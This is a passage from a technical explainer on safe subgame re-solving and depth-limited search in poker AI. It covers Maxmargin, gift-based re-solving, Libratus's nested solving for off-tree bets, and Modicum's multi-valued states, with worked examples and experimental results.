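Suppose that, from every information set through which the opponent can enter the subgame, a best response to the new strategy earns no more than a best response to the blueprint did. Burch and colleagues prove that inserting the new strategy into the blueprint then produces a complete strategy that is no more exploitable than the original.

The proof works backwards from the subgame to the start of the game. At each of the opponent's earlier decisions, the best-response value is the highest value among the available actions. Each action's value is an average over what may follow, weighted by chance and by the player's own strategy, which has not changed outside the subgame. If none of the opponent's values in the subgame rises, no average or maximum calculated from them can rise either. The opponent's value at the start of the game, which determines exploitability,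 therefore cannot rise. The averages do not use the opponent's earlier choices as weights, so the guarantee holds no matter how the opponent reached the subgame.

A solution of the gadget game satisfies the theorem's condition. The opponent can always secure the alternative payoff by declining to enter the subgame, and the player can prevent any higher payoff by following the blueprint. At equilibrium the opponent therefore receives exactly the alternative payoff, so entering cannot be worth more.

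This argument applies to two-player zero-sum games in which the players remember everything they have done and observed. It also requires exact alternative payoffs and an exact solution of the gadget game. With approximate ones, exploitability may rise by up to

(n − 1)·ε₁ + ε₂,

where n is the number of information sets through which the opponent can enter, ε₁ is the largest amount by which a stored value falls short of the true best-response value, and ε₂ is the error in solving the gadget game. The opponent in a hold'em subgame may have any of more than a thousand hands, so in the worst case small errors in the stored values could add up to a large one.

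Burch and colleagues tested safe and unsafe re-solving in Leduc hold'em, the six-card game. They computed an almost exact equilibrium, discarded the strategy for the second betting round and rebuilt it. The safe version's exploitability kept falling as the solver ran longer, while the unsafe version's levelled off at about 0.08 chips per hand. In a second test, they began with a blueprint that didn't distinguish between some of the cards and was exploitable for 0.382 chips per hand. Exploitability fell to between 0.23 and 0.29 with safe re-solving but was 0.39 with unsafe re-solving. In direct play against the original blueprint, however, the unsafe strategy won about 0.004 chips per hand more than the safe one.

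### Making the smallest improvement as large as possible

Resolving only requires that the opponent's values do not rise. Moravcik, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *Refining Subgames in Large Imperfect Information Games*, try to lower them. They define the subgame margin as the smallest fall in the opponent's value across the information sets through which the opponent can enter the subgame. Their method, Maxmargin, finds the strategy with the largest margin.

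In Coin Toss, suppose the guesser guesses heads with probability h and tails with probability t. The owner's value then falls by 2h − 1 with heads and by 2t − 0.5 with tails. The smaller fall is largest when the two are equal, at h = 5/8 and t = 3/8, where both are $0.25. The owner still sells heads for $0.50 but now earns only $0.25 by playing tails, so the guesser loses $0.375 on average.

CFR can find this strategy if the gadget game is changed so that the owner chooses which coin to start with and every payoff is reduced by the alternative payoff for that coin. A sensible owner picks the coin for which the guesser has improved least, so the guesser has to focus on improving its result for that coin.

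A positive margin also guarantees that, if the opponent's best response enters the subgame, exploitability falls by at least the margin times the probability that chance and the player's own actions lead there. In Coin Toss, the best response enters with tails, which comes up half the time, so the guaranteed reduction is $0.125, exactly the difference between $0.50 and $0.375.

Schmid reports a comparison in full no-limit hold'em, using an improved version of Nyx, a program that came second in the 2014 computer poker competition. The researchers re-solved about 2,000 subgames from the last betting round with each method. With a big blind of 100 chips, the average margin was 101.5 for Maxmargin, 8.8 for Resolving and −518.5 for unsafe solving. The negative figure means that in a typical subgame, unsafe solving made at least one of the opponent's possible hands far more profitable than it had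 been against the blueprint. It does not measure how exploitable the whole strategy is, because a best response might never bring that hand to that subgame.

### Gifts from the opponent

Maxmargin concedes $0.375 in Coin Toss because it defends too heavily against heads, while one solution of the simpler gadget game concedes only $0.25. Against the blueprint, an owner who plays heads earns $0 but could have sold for $0.50, a difference Brown and Sandholm call a gift. The guesser can therefore guess tails more often, letting the value of playing heads rise by as much as $0.50 without making it more attractive than selling.

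Reach subgame solving adds gifts to the alternative payoffs, where a gift is the amount an owner gives up by mistakenly playing on. The payoff for heads rises from $0 to $0.50, while the payoff for tails stays at $0.50 because an owner with tails makes no mistake by playing on. Since the payoffs are now equal, Maxmargin's solution is to guess heads and tails half the time each, which concedes $0.25.

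| Method | Guessing strategy | Owner's average with a best response |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe solving | Always heads | $0.75 |
| Blueprint | Heads 1/2, tails 1/4, forfeit 1/4 | $0.50 |
| Resolving | Heads at least 1/2, tails at least 1/4 | $0.25 to $0.50 |
| Maxmargin | Heads 5/8, tails 3/8 | $0.375 |
| Reach-Maxmargin | Heads 1/2, tails 1/2 | $0.25 |
| Optimum | Heads 1/4, tails 3/4 | $0 |

The program must not use the same gift more than once. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a version of Coin Toss in which, after the owner plays on, a public coin flip sends both players to one of two identical guessing subgames. The blueprint guesses heads and tails equally often in both, so playing on is worth $0 whichever way the owner's coin landed. The owner's best response is to sell with heads and play on with tails, which averages $0.25. The gift for heads is again $0.50.

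If the guesser re-solved only the first subgame, the owner's value for heads there could rise to $1. Play reaches that subgame only half the time, so the overall value of playing heads would rise to just $0.50. The guesser could then choose tails every time in the first subgame and concede nothing overall. But a program re-solves whichever subgame it reaches, which has the same effect as re-solving both in advance. If it always guessed tails in both, playing heads would be worth $1, the owner would stop selling, and the guesser would again concede $0.25 on average.

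Dividing the gift prevents this. If the owner's value for heads may rise to at most $0.50 in each subgame, playing heads can never become better than selling. Reach-Maxmargin then produces a strategy that guesses heads 3/8 of the time and tails 5/8 in both subgames, conceding $0.125. Maxmargin would happen to find the optimum in this game if it used the whole gift twice, but no theorem guarantees this in general.

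A gift may also be smaller than it was under the blueprint. If selling leads to a subgame of its own, re-solving that subgame might reduce the value of selling heads from $0.50 to $0.25. Counting the full $0.50 would still be safe, because the owner could not earn more than against the blueprint, but some of the expected improvement could be lost. To guarantee an improvement as well, Brown and Sandholm count only what the opponent could have gained from actions that end the game at once, such as folding in poker.

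### When the blueprint is very poor

The guarantee of being no worse than the blueprint means little if the blueprint is bad. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) gives an extreme example. The opponent secretly chooses Rock, Paper or Scissors, and the player's blueprint always answers with Rock. It wins 1 point against Scissors, draws with Rock and loses 1 point to Paper. A safe strategy has to do at least as well as the blueprint against each move. Only Rock wins a full point against Scissors, so the only solution of both the Resolving and the Maxmargin gadget is to always play Rock.

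The alternative payoffs cause the problem in this example. An opponent who declines with Scissors gets only −1, so the player cannot give up any of the profit against Scissors to defend against Paper. If all three alternative payoffs were 0, which is what each move earns at equilibrium, the same gadget would return the equilibrium strategy.

### Estimating what good play is worth

This suggests setting the alternative payoffs to estimates of what the opponent would earn if both players played well, instead of what the opponent can earn against the blueprint. Brown and Sandholm compare the result with the best reachable strategy, which is the least exploitable strategy a program could get by changing only the subgames. If the alternative payoffs equalled the opponent's best-response values against that strategy, safe re-solving would do at least as well as that strategy. In Coin Toss, these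 values are $0.50 for heads and −$0.50 for tails, and the gadget game's only solution is the optimal 25–75 mixture.

A program does not know these values exactly, but it may estimate them well even from a poor blueprint. Brown and Sandholm solved a version of hold'em with only two betting rounds, in which the second player wins about 37 mbb per hand at equilibrium. Solving a reduced game 0.02% as large gave an estimate of 35, although the resulting strategy for the first player could be beaten by 112 mbb per hand.

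They prove that if every estimate is within Δ of the correct value, Maxmargin produces a strategy whose exploitability is at most 2Δ above that of the best reachable strategy. The first Δ arises because the best reachable strategy may give the opponent up to Δ more than the estimates. Maxmargin considers that strategy too, so its solution cannot give the opponent more than Δ above the estimates. The second Δ arises because the estimates themselves may be up to Δ too high. The rest of the proof carries these values back to the start of the game, as in the earlier theorem.

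In Coin Toss, suppose the estimates are $0.40 for heads and −$0.40 for tails, each wrong by $0.10. Maxmargin then has the guesser choose heads 30% of the time and tails 70%. The owner sells for $0.50 when the coin lands heads and plays when it lands tails, losing $0.40 on average. The guesser therefore concedes an average of $0.05 per game, well below the limit of $0.20.

The bound no longer refers to the blueprint, and with bad estimates the new strategy can be more exploitable than the old one. A program can restore the original guarantee by adding the conditions from ordinary Resolving as extra constraints, but this rules out some better strategies. The proof uses Maxmargin and covers games in which all actions are public. Brown and Sandholm found that, with estimated payoffs, Resolving works far better in practice than Maxmargin, which relies too heavily on the estimates being accurate.

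Re-solving can also go wrong by treating estimated values as exact. Suppose the opponent might hold either of two hands, estimated to be worth 1 and 10 to them. One strategy reduces these values to 0.99 and 9.99, while another changes them to 1.01 and 0. The usual safety conditions exclude the second strategy because the first hand gains 0.01, which could easily be less than the estimate's error. Distributional alternative payoffs replace each estimate with a range of possible values. The gadget game draws a payoff from that range and shows it only to the opponent, who then chooses between taking it and entering the subgame. A tiny increase in one hand's value now makes the opponent only slightly more likely to enter, so a large improvement against the other hand can outweigh it.

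### What the methods achieved in poker

Brown and Sandholm measured all these methods in simplified versions of hold'em, small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. The flop games end after the second betting round and the turn game after the third, and each allows only a few bet sizes. The blueprints grouped similar hands, while the re-solved subgames kept every hand separate. The column headings give the number of groups. Before grouping, there were up to 1,286,792 combinations of hands and shared cards in the flop games and about 55 million in the turn game. The figures are exploitability in mbb per hand.

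| Method | Small flop game, 30,000 groups | Large flop game, 200 groups | Large flop game, 30,000 groups | Turn game, 20,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 9.1 | 283.7 | 41.4 | 345.5 |
| Unsafe solving | 0.6 | 65.6 | 396.8 | 79.3 |
| Resolving | 5.4 | 179.6 | 23.1 | 251.8 |
| Maxmargin | 4.3 | 134.7 | 19.5 | 234.4 |
| Reach-Maxmargin, gifts divided | 4.1 | 134.0 | 18.8 | 233.5 |
| Reach-Maxmargin, gifts undivided | 2.6 | 130.3 | 16.4 | 175.5 |
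| Resolving with estimates | 2.4 | 52.6 | 30.1 | 76.4 |
| The same, with distributional payoffs | 3.4 | 49.6 | 10.5 | 74.4 |
| The same, with divided gifts | 2.3 | 49.3 | 9.8 | 72.6 |
| The same, with undivided gifts | 1.7 | 49.1 | 8.8 | 70.7 |

The third column shows why safety matters. In the large flop game with 30,000 groups, unsafe solving made a fairly good blueprint almost ten times as exploitable, while every other method improved it. This was unsafe solving's only failure in the nine combinations of game and blueprint tested. In the other eight, it beat Resolving, Maxmargin and Reach-Maxmargin, often by a wide margin, and in two of them it had the lowest exploitability of any method. But a program's designers usually can't tell in advance whether unsafe solving will help or hurt, because nobody can calculate exact exploitability in the full game.

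The variant in the last row lacks the guarantee but did best in the remaining seven combinations. In the large flop game with 30,000 groups, estimated payoffs alone did worse than ordinary Resolving. Adding distributional payoffs fixed this, but made the result slightly worse in the small flop game with the same number of groups.

Divided gifts helped very little in these games because there are 1,755 essentially different sets of three shared cards, so each subgame receives a tiny share, and most subgames don't need theirs. Brown and Sandholm therefore also multiplied the shares by 1,755 (labelled "undivided" in the table), which usually gave better results. In a separate test, multiplying by about 1,000 worked best, while multiplying by 100,000 made Reach-Maxmargin worse than Maxmargin without gifts.

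### Choosing among the solutions of a gadget game

Most of this work compares ways of constructing a gadget game. In January 2026, Kubíček and colleagues showed that it also matters which of the game's solutions the solver returns. Their example is a version of Matching Pennies in which the opponent secretly chooses heads or tails and the player tries to match it. The player scores 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, or can forfeit for a score of −1. At equilibrium the player chooses heads and tails equally often and averages 0.5.

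The blueprint forfeits half the time and chooses heads the other half, so the player averages 0 against heads and −0.5 against tails. A best response therefore limits the player to an average of −0.5, which makes the blueprint's exploitability 1.0. In the Resolving gadget, any strategy that does at least as well as the blueprint against both choices is a solution. Both the blueprint itself and the equilibrium strategy, whose exploitability is 0, qualify. They have the same value in the gadget game because the opponent can decline before the difference between them matters. Maxmargin's only solution is to choose heads 75% of the time and tails 25%, which has an exploitability of 0.25.

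Kubíček and colleagues propose choosing a solution they call a gadget game sequential equilibrium. The solver makes the opponent enter through every information set with at least a tiny probability, then finds the strategy the player approaches as this probability shrinks to zero. This gives the player a reason to play well even where a sensible opponent would decline to enter. In the Matching Pennies example, forfeiting now lowers the player's expected payoff, so no solution of the Resolving gadget includes it, and exploitability cannot exceed 0.5.

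The tiny probabilities need not be equal. The researchers recommend making them proportional to how often the opponent would reach each information set under the blueprint. Unsafe solving also uses these frequencies, but here they only break ties between strategies that are already safe.

The researchers tested the method in Leduc hold'em, Liar's Dice and a five-card version of Goofspiel, a game of secret bids. For each game, they used 25 blueprints from different stages of a CFR calculation and 20 random ones. In some cases, the refined solutions reduced exploitability by more than 50% compared with those from a standard solver. With the blueprint as the tie-breaker, Resolving performed about as well as unsafe solving when the blueprint was poor, and it kept its guarantee when the blueprint was good. In Leduc, it also beat Maxmargin, which had been widely regarded as the better gadget. The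 method requires a small change to CFR and, in some cases, more iterations. The researchers have not yet tested it in full-sized hold'em.

The tie-breaker depends on the opponent's strategy in the blueprint, which is a misleading guide in Coin Toss. In the blueprint, the owner plays on more often with heads, so the refined solution guesses heads as often as safety allows, which is 75% of the time. It never forfeits, but an owner with tails still wins $0.50 on average by playing on. The guesser therefore concedes $0.50, the same as with the blueprint and the most that any solution of the Resolving gadget concedes. In Rock-Paper-Scissors with the blueprint that always plays Rock, there is only one solution, so there is no tie to break.

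### Re-solving with neural networks

The methods described so far list every position in the subgame, which is impossible in many large games. In August 2026, Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm presented a version that uses samples instead, in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*. A neural network stores the blueprint, and during play the program trains that network further on the current subgame. A second network generates possible starting positions, and a small temporary one represents the opponent's decision to enter the subgame or decline it for an alternative payoff. That payoff is an estimate of what the opponent would earn if both players followed the blueprint.

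The safety theorem applies only if this training reaches an equilibrium of the gadget game with accurate payoffs. In small games, the method substantially improved weak blueprints. But in Goofspiel and Leduc it made the strongest ones slightly more exploitable, even with extra training time. The researchers suspect that the training had not fully converged in earlier subgames and that errors in samples and estimated payoffs also contributed.

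They also examine a different kind of protection, a penalty for moving away from the blueprint. If a program applies the penalty throughout a whole game, the exploitability of the resulting strategy is at most

ε + R·√(4ε/η),

where ε is the blueprint's exploitability, R is the largest possible payoff and η is the strength of the penalty. With R = 1, η = 1 and a blueprint exploitable by 0.01, the limit is 0.21, so the strategy could still become much worse. If the program re-solves only a subgame while trusting the blueprint's beliefs, even this limit may not hold for the full game. In practice, the penalty kept unsafe solving close to equilibrium in two very small games where the blueprint was already good.

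In games too large for exact measurement, Kubicek and colleagues played re-solving programs against a blueprint given the same amount of extra computing time for general training. Re-solving won more than 80% of games of Battleship. Unsafe re-solving often scored better than re-solving with the gadget, but in these matches it did not face an opponent trained to exploit it.

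## How did Libratus respond to bets missing from its reduced game?

Methods for re-solving a subgame improve a strategy already in the blueprint, but the blueprint has no strategy for responding to an off-tree bet, which is one missing from the reduced game. Older poker programs treated such a bet as if it were one in their reduced game. Libratus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University, still did this early in a hand, when the rest of the game was too large to solve during play. Later in the hand, it calculated a new strategy for the exact amount the opponent had bet.

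### The blueprint

Libratus started from a reduced game with about 10^12 decision points instead of the full game's 10^161. Most of its bets were simple fractions or multiples of the pot, based on the sizes that earlier competition programs had used most often. An optimisation algorithm picked the sizes for the first few actions of a hand. In the reduced game, the opponent had more bets to choose from than Libratus did. Brown and Sandholm explain in *Libratus*, a short 2017 demonstration paper, that this reduces the error from rounding the opponent's bets. It also puts the detail on the opponent's side, where missing actions do the most damage.

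In the first two betting rounds, the reduced game kept every hand separate. In the third, it sorted 55 million combinations of private and shared cards into 2.5 million groups. In the fourth, it sorted 2.4 billion combinations into 1.25 million groups, or nearly 2,000 per group. The grouping could be this coarse because Libratus never played the blueprint's strategy in the last two rounds and used that part of the blueprint only to estimate what each hand was worth.

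To solve the reduced game, Libratus used a form of CFR that samples. In each simulated hand, the algorithm tries every action for one player but draws the other player's actions at random from the current strategy. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, describe a change that made it about three times as fast. During the second half of the run, if an action's regret R had fallen below a negative threshold C, the algorithm explored that action only with probability

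K / (K + C − R),

where K is a positive constant. An action whose regret was K below the threshold was therefore still explored half the time, and a minimum probability kept even the worst actions from disappearing altogether.

### The first two rounds: treating $101 as $100

In the first two rounds, Libratus looked up its decisions in the blueprint. If the opponent bet an amount missing from the blueprint, Libratus used the blueprint's reply to a nearby amount, a method called action translation. Treating a bet of $101 as $100 does little harm because the best replies are almost the same. Treating a bet of $150 as $100 or $200 can do more harm because the best reply to $150 may be quite different from the best reply to either.

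The earlier betting example, with a $1,000 pot and a bettor equally likely to hold a winning or a losing hand, shows how an opponent can profit from translation. The caller's model contains only a $1,000 bet, which the caller calls half the time. If the bettor bets $1,500 and the caller treats it as $1,000, a winning hand earns $1,750 on average instead of $1,500. Bluffing would lose money, so the bettor checks losing hands. The bettor's overall average rises from $750 to $875. The caller should call a $1,500 bet only 40% of the time, which would hold the bettor to $800.

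Libratus limited this kind of loss by including many bet sizes in the first two rounds, so the nearest one was seldom far from the actual bet. Brown and Sandholm did not expect re-solving to do better in those rounds. The remaining game was so large that Libratus would have had to group hands together to solve it in time, whereas the blueprint already treated each hand separately.

### From the third round: a new subgame after each bet

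When play reached the third round, or earlier if no further bets were possible, Libratus stopped following the blueprint and solved the rest of the hand. The new subgame ran to the end of the game, kept every hand separate and contained a dense selection of bets. Each time the opponent bet after that, Libratus built and solved another subgame starting from the exact amount, a method called nested solving. It did this even when the current subgame already included the opponent's bet, although only a missing bet strictly required a new subgame.

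Libratus also varied its own bet sizes from hand to hand, so its opponents kept facing amounts they had not prepared for. The first time it solved a subgame in a hand, it raised or lowered all its bet sizes by the same random percentage, up to 8%.

### Starting after the bet or before it

Brown and Sandholm describe two forms of nested solving, "inexpensive" and "expensive". Libratus used the inexpensive form to answer off-tree bets. This form starts the subgame just after the off-tree bet. The opponent's alternative payoff is an estimate of the most they could have earned with the same hand by choosing an action in the model. An opponent who declines to enter the gadget game in effect takes back the off-tree bet and chooses an action in the model instead.

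In the form that takes more computation, the program goes back to the point before the opponent bet, adds the missing bet to the choices there, and solves everything that follows. It has to recalculate its replies to every bet the opponent could have made, including the one they made. If the missing bet is the first action of the game, the program has to solve the whole game again. In the safe version, the alternative payoff is an estimate of what the opponent's hand was worth at the start of this larger subgame.

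Unsafe solving, which has no alternative payoff, works only in the expensive form, where the subgame starts before the missing bet. It requires the probability that the opponent reaches the start of the subgame with each hand. The blueprint provides these probabilities for play up to the bet, but it has no probability for the bet itself, so unsafe solving can't start after it.

### Why the strict safety guarantee had to go

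Ordinary safe re-solving guarantees that the new strategy will be no more exploitable than the old one. After an off-tree bet there is no old strategy for responding, so the program would first have to create one by translation and then calculate the opponent's best response to it. Brown and Sandholm rejected this approach because the calculation might be slow and the translated strategy would be a poor standard to preserve.

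In the betting example, the strict promise would make the caller repeat the mistake. Against a caller who treats $1,500 as $1,000, a $1,500 bet earns $1,750 with a winning hand and loses $250 with a losing one. If the bettor may not do better with either hand, the caller must still call exactly half the time. The bet is a gift when the hand is a losing one, since the bettor would do better to check. Allowing for that gift loosens the condition, but calling half the time still satisfies it.

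The version that needs less computation uses alternative payoffs of $1,500 for the winning hand and $0 for the losing hand, the most that each can earn with the actions in the model. No strategy can hold the bettor to both figures, because the caller would have to call at most a third of the time to stop the winning hand from gaining and at least 40% of the time to stop the bluff from making a profit. The bettor is better off with the larger bet available, so a guarantee that the bettor gains nothing from it would be false. The gadget game still gives a good answer. With Resolving, the caller calls 40% of the time, which is exactly right. With Maxmargin, the caller calls 37.5% of the time, and the bettor earns an average of $812.50 instead of $800.

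The 2Δ bound for estimated payoffs replaces the strict guarantee, but it is useful only if the estimates are accurate. According to Brown and Sandholm, a model usually needs only a few near-optimal actions to produce accurate estimates. A program can therefore respond well to a huge range of bets without considering most of them beforehand, as long as the missing bets would not have made the opponent much better off.

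The bound does not cover everything Libratus did. When a hand first reached the third round, Libratus used unsafe solving, which needed less information from the blueprint and often worked well in practice, then switched to safe solving for the rest of the hand. Even then, its subgames left out most legal bets. The theorem requires the solver to find the largest possible margin, which Brown and Sandholm can ensure when the subgame is not reduced. According to the demonstration paper, Libratus's solutions were guaranteed to be no worse than the blueprint. The fuller paper is more careful and acknowledges that, in theory, using estimates can make a strategy more exploitable.

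### A test with one bet missing

Brown and Sandholm compared nested solving with translation in a game small enough for exact measurement, a version of hold'em that ends after the second betting round. Players could bet 0.5, 0.75 or 1 times the pot, with at most one bet in the first round and three in the second. One player's model left out the 0.75 bet but was otherwise complete, with no grouping of hands. The opponent could use all three sizes.

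Whenever the opponent bet 0.75 times the pot, the player either translated the bet or solved a new subgame to the end of the game. The new subgame also left out later 0.75 bets, so the player solved another if the opponent made that bet again. The translation method was the best then known, and it randomly treats the bet as one of the two nearest sizes in the reduced game.

| Response to the 0.75 bet | Start of subgame | Exploitability (mbb per hand) |
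|---|---|---|
| Randomised translation | none | 1,465 |
| Resolving | after the bet | 150.2 |
| Reach-Maxmargin | before the bet | 149.2 |
| Unsafe solving | before the bet | 148.3 |
| Maxmargin | after the bet | 122.0 |
| Reach-Maxmargin | after the bet | 119.1 |

With translation, a single missing bet size made the player more exploitable than folding every hand. Nested solving reduced that exploitability by about nine tenths, whichever method the player used. Unsafe solving did about as well as Resolving, so most of the improvement came from calculating a reply to the actual bet, and the choice of gadget mattered much less. The form that needs more computation brought no benefit here, since Reach-Maxmargin did better when it solved the smaller subgame that starts after the bet.

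The remaining 119 mbb per hand is more than twice a strong professional's usual win rate. The conditions were also favourable. The missing bet lay between two bets in the model, so the estimated payoffs were probably accurate, and the opponent had no other unfamiliar sizes to try. If the model had no bets above the pot, its payoff estimates might be far too low for an opponent who bet three times the pot. The player could also solve to the end of the game from the first round, which Libratus could not do in full hold'em. The experiment therefore supports the way Libratus played the last two rounds, but not its reliance on rounding bet sizes in the first two.

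### Adding bets overnight

Libratus used a separate method for the first betting round. At the end of each day of its 2017 match against professionals, it chose three of its opponents' bet sizes, based on how often they had been used and how far each was from the nearest size in the blueprint. It calculated replies to these overnight. Three was about as many as the available computers could handle in 24 hours. If a calculation had converged well enough by morning, Libratus added the bet and the new strategy for answering it to the blueprint.

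The opponents' play determined which missing bets Libratus added, but its new strategies did not target those opponents' mistakes. Libratus aimed for equilibrium play after the added bets, so the new strategies would help against any opponent. Brown and Sandholm largely avoided exploiting particular opponents because a program that departs from equilibrium to do so usually becomes exploitable itself.

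The overnight calculation normally included both the new bet and a standard alternative, so that Libratus did not assume the opponent would always bet the new amount. A riskier version, which came closer to exploiting the opponent, left out the alternative. The opponent could still choose that alternative in the real game, and the resulting strategy may depend on them never doing so. Libratus therefore used such a strategy only against an opponent who chose the new bet most of the time.

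### Matches against programs and people

Before the match, Brown and Sandholm tested Libratus against their own Baby Tartanian8, which had won the 2016 computer competition. The blueprint alone lost by 8 mbb per hand (margin of error 15). With nested solving, Libratus won by 63 (margin of error 28). Only a little of this lead seems to come from Baby Tartanian8 rounding unfamiliar bets, because Libratus still won by 59 when it used only bets that its opponent's model contained.

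Brown and Sandholm also tried deleting the blueprint's least likely actions in the last two rounds, because they thought many were left over from an unfinished calculation. The blueprint then beat Baby Tartanian8 by 18 mbb per hand instead of losing by 8, although the margins of error overlap. They warn that deleting actions makes a strategy more predictable and so more exploitable, even though it improves results against opponents who do not adapt. The full version of Libratus did not delete actions this way in those rounds.

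In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands of heads-up no-limit hold'em over 20 days against four specialists, Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McCauley and Jimmy Chou. The four players shared $200,000 in prize money. Each was guaranteed $20,000, and the rest depended on how much better they did than the weakest of the four. Libratus won by 147 mbb per hand, or about 17,600 big blinds in total, and beat each player individually. Brown and colleagues later gave the margin of error as 77 mbb per hand. If the hands were independent, a result this good would be very unlikely to come from luck. They were not fully independent, because both sides adapted during the match, but this does not cast serious doubt on the win.

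The match showed that Libratus could beat some of the world's best players, which no program had done before in this game. It did not measure how much Libratus could lose to a best response. Calculating a best response requires knowing the probability of every action with every hand, while the professionals had to infer Libratus's strategy from the hands they saw. Libratus also varied its bets and filled gaps overnight, which made its strategy harder to infer. Its win does not put an upper limit on its exploitability, though a loss to some opponent would have set a lower limit, as local best response did for the older competition programs. Brown and Sandholm calculated exploitability only in the smaller games, so the case that Libratus was hard to exploit rests on those experiments and the theory.

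### What it cost

The whole project used about 25 million core hours (one core hour is one processor core running for an hour). Brown and Sandholm attribute about 13 million to experiments and evaluation, 6 million to the blueprint, 3 million to nested solving and 3 million to the overnight repairs. The blueprint and the repairs ran on 196 nodes of the Bridges supercomputer in Pittsburgh, each with 128 gigabytes of memory. During play, each game needed 50 nodes to solve subgames.

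Libratus needed much of this computation because its subgames, by design, always ran to the end of the game, so it could not solve them in real time until a hand was about half over. Its play before that point had to come from the blueprint. A year later, Modicum used less than a thousandth as much computing power and memory.

### Real-time solving in 2026

GTO Wizard AI, owned by a company that sells poker training tools, is the best documented of today's strong programs. It combines neural networks with equilibrium-finding algorithms and computes its strategies during play, for any bet size and a wide range of stack sizes. Provost and colleagues, who work for the company, report that it beat Slumbot by 194 ± 41 mbb per hand over 150,000 hands in 2022. *PokerSkill* (2026), a paper on poker play by language models, still treats that result as the state of the art.

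Some of that margin may come from Slumbot's weakness against unfamiliar bets. Provost and colleagues describe GTO Wizard AI's exploitability as close to zero but give no measurement for the full game. Libratus's published margins were against different opponents, so it is hard to say how much stronger GTO Wizard AI is.

The desktop solver that Li and Huang described in May 2026 needs only five processor threads and one graphics processor (GPU). On a small subgame from the last betting round, its strategy was about a seventh as exploitable as the one PokerRL, an efficient open-source solver, produced in the same time.

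In September, *GPU-CFR* (Li and Huang, 2026) timed a newer solver on one of Libratus's own subgames from the last betting round, with 96,159 information sets and 36 million positions. A single data-centre GPU ran 1,000 iterations in about 14 seconds, excluding setup, and reduced exploitability to about 11 chips, roughly a tenth of a big blind. A rival GPU solver did slightly better in 12 seconds. A fast open-source program on one CPU thread took 46 minutes to run 200 iterations.

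These are measurements of speed within a given game tree. The solver from May still considers only two or three raise sizes at a time, so an opponent can bet an amount it has left out. But because its search stops at a depth limit, it can calculate a new response even in the first two betting rounds, where Libratus had to round the bet to a size in its reduced game.

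## How can a search stop before the end of the game?

Unlike Libratus, Modicum sometimes stops its search before the end of the game. In the first two betting rounds, it searches only to the end of the current round and uses numerical values in place of all the cards and bets still to come. From the third round on, it solves the whole remaining game.

### Why one number per position fails

A chess program that knew the result of perfect play from every position could play perfectly by looking one move ahead and picking the move with the best result. Brown and colleagues use Rock-Paper-Scissors+, where a win counts double if either player chooses Scissors, to show that this doesn't work when information is hidden. In their example, the player moves first and keeps the move secret until the opponent has answered. The player searches only one move ahead, so there are three positions at the depth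 limit, one for each move. At equilibrium the opponent answers with Rock 40% of the time, Paper 40% and Scissors 20%, so each of these positions is worth 0. Based on these values, always playing Scissors appears to be as good as the equilibrium strategy, but in the real game it loses 2 points per round to an opponent who answers with Rock.

The three zeros are correct if the opponent always plays the 40–40–20 mixture, since a player who always chooses Scissors then averages 0. But an opponent who notices that the player always chooses Scissors will change their strategy, and the zeros don't account for this.

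Exact equilibrium values are still useful in many cases. Kroer and Sandholm (2020), in *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games*, studied a player that looks only a few moves ahead against an opponent that tries to exploit this. In experiments on two recreational games, the short-sighted player often obtained the full value of the game when it knew the value of each position at some equilibrium. They also constructed a counterexample proving that these values are not always enough. Their short-sighted player knows the opponent's strategy when choosing a move, an advantage that a poker program does not have.

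### Letting the opponent choose how play continues

Brown and colleagues' solution is to give each position at the depth limit several values and let the opponent choose among them. They call this multi-valued states (MVS). Each value belongs to a continuation strategy, a fixed way for the opponent to play from the limit to the end of the game. The method works as follows:

1. The program computes a blueprint for both players in advance.
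2. It prepares a short menu of continuation strategies for the opponent.
3. For each position h at the limit and each continuation k, it estimates v(h, k), the searching player's average result if that player follows the blueprint from h onward and the opponent follows k.
4. It adds one last decision for the opponent at the limit, which is to pick a continuation from the menu. The opponent may randomise, but must make the same choice at all positions they cannot tell apart. The pick ends the game and pays v(h, k).
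5. It solves this shortened game with an ordinary method such as CFR and keeps the searching player's strategy.

The opponent's best pick at an information set J is the continuation k with the smallest total

Σ P(h)·v(h, k), taken over all positions h in J,

where P(h) is the probability that chance and the searching player's own choices lead to h. In Rock-Paper-Scissors+, J contains all three positions, and their probabilities are simply how often the player chooses Rock, Paper and Scissors (r, p and s). If the opponent continues with Rock, the three positions are worth 0, +1 and −2, so the total is p − 2s. Always playing Scissors now scores −2, and the solver has a reason to avoid it.

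The rule that the opponent must choose once for the whole information set is essential. An opponent who could choose separately for each position would answer Rock with Paper, Paper with Scissors and Scissors with Rock. The three moves would then be worth −1, −2 and −2, and the search would recommend always playing Rock. In poker, such an opponent would in effect see the player's cards.

A similar mistake can occur at the start of a search. *Look-ahead Search on Top of Policy Networks in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček, Burch and Lisý, 2023) gives the example of a small game of Battleships in which each player has one ship left to find. If a player searches only from positions that match their own board, the calculation treats the location of the player's ship as known to the opponent. The modelled opponent sinks it before the player can win, so every move appears to lose and the search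 recommends shooting at random.

The opponent picks from the menu only in the calculation. A real opponent announces no choice at the end of a betting round, and the program runs a new search when play gets there. The menu covers only play after the limit. If a search starts in the middle of a hand, the opponent may also have played differently before that point than the search assumes. Modicum used unsafe solving in the first two rounds, so it had no guarantee against this.

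### Two restrictions after the limit

In the shortened game, the searching player must follow the blueprint after the limit, and the opponent must choose from the menu. As with missing actions, restricting the searching player can only lower the computed value, and restricting the opponent can only raise it.

The method needs less computation because it fixes the searching player's strategy after the depth limit. Once the opponent picks a continuation, the average result is settled, and a single number can replace the rest of the game. If the blueprint were an exact equilibrium, this restriction would do no harm. An opponent who can respond in any way after the limit can hold the searching player to the value of the game, so that player can do no better before the limit than to play an equilibrium strategy. Brown and colleagues prove that if the opponent can choose any pure continuation (one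 that never randomises), the values against an exact equilibrium are enough to recover an equilibrium strategy before the limit.

The size of the menu determines which mistakes the search can detect. Kovařík and colleagues point out that a player has an incentive to avoid a mistake only if the opponent's set of strategies is rich enough to punish it. They say an inaccurate blueprint and a short menu could together produce a highly exploitable strategy, but conjecture that in practice the two errors are more likely to cancel out.

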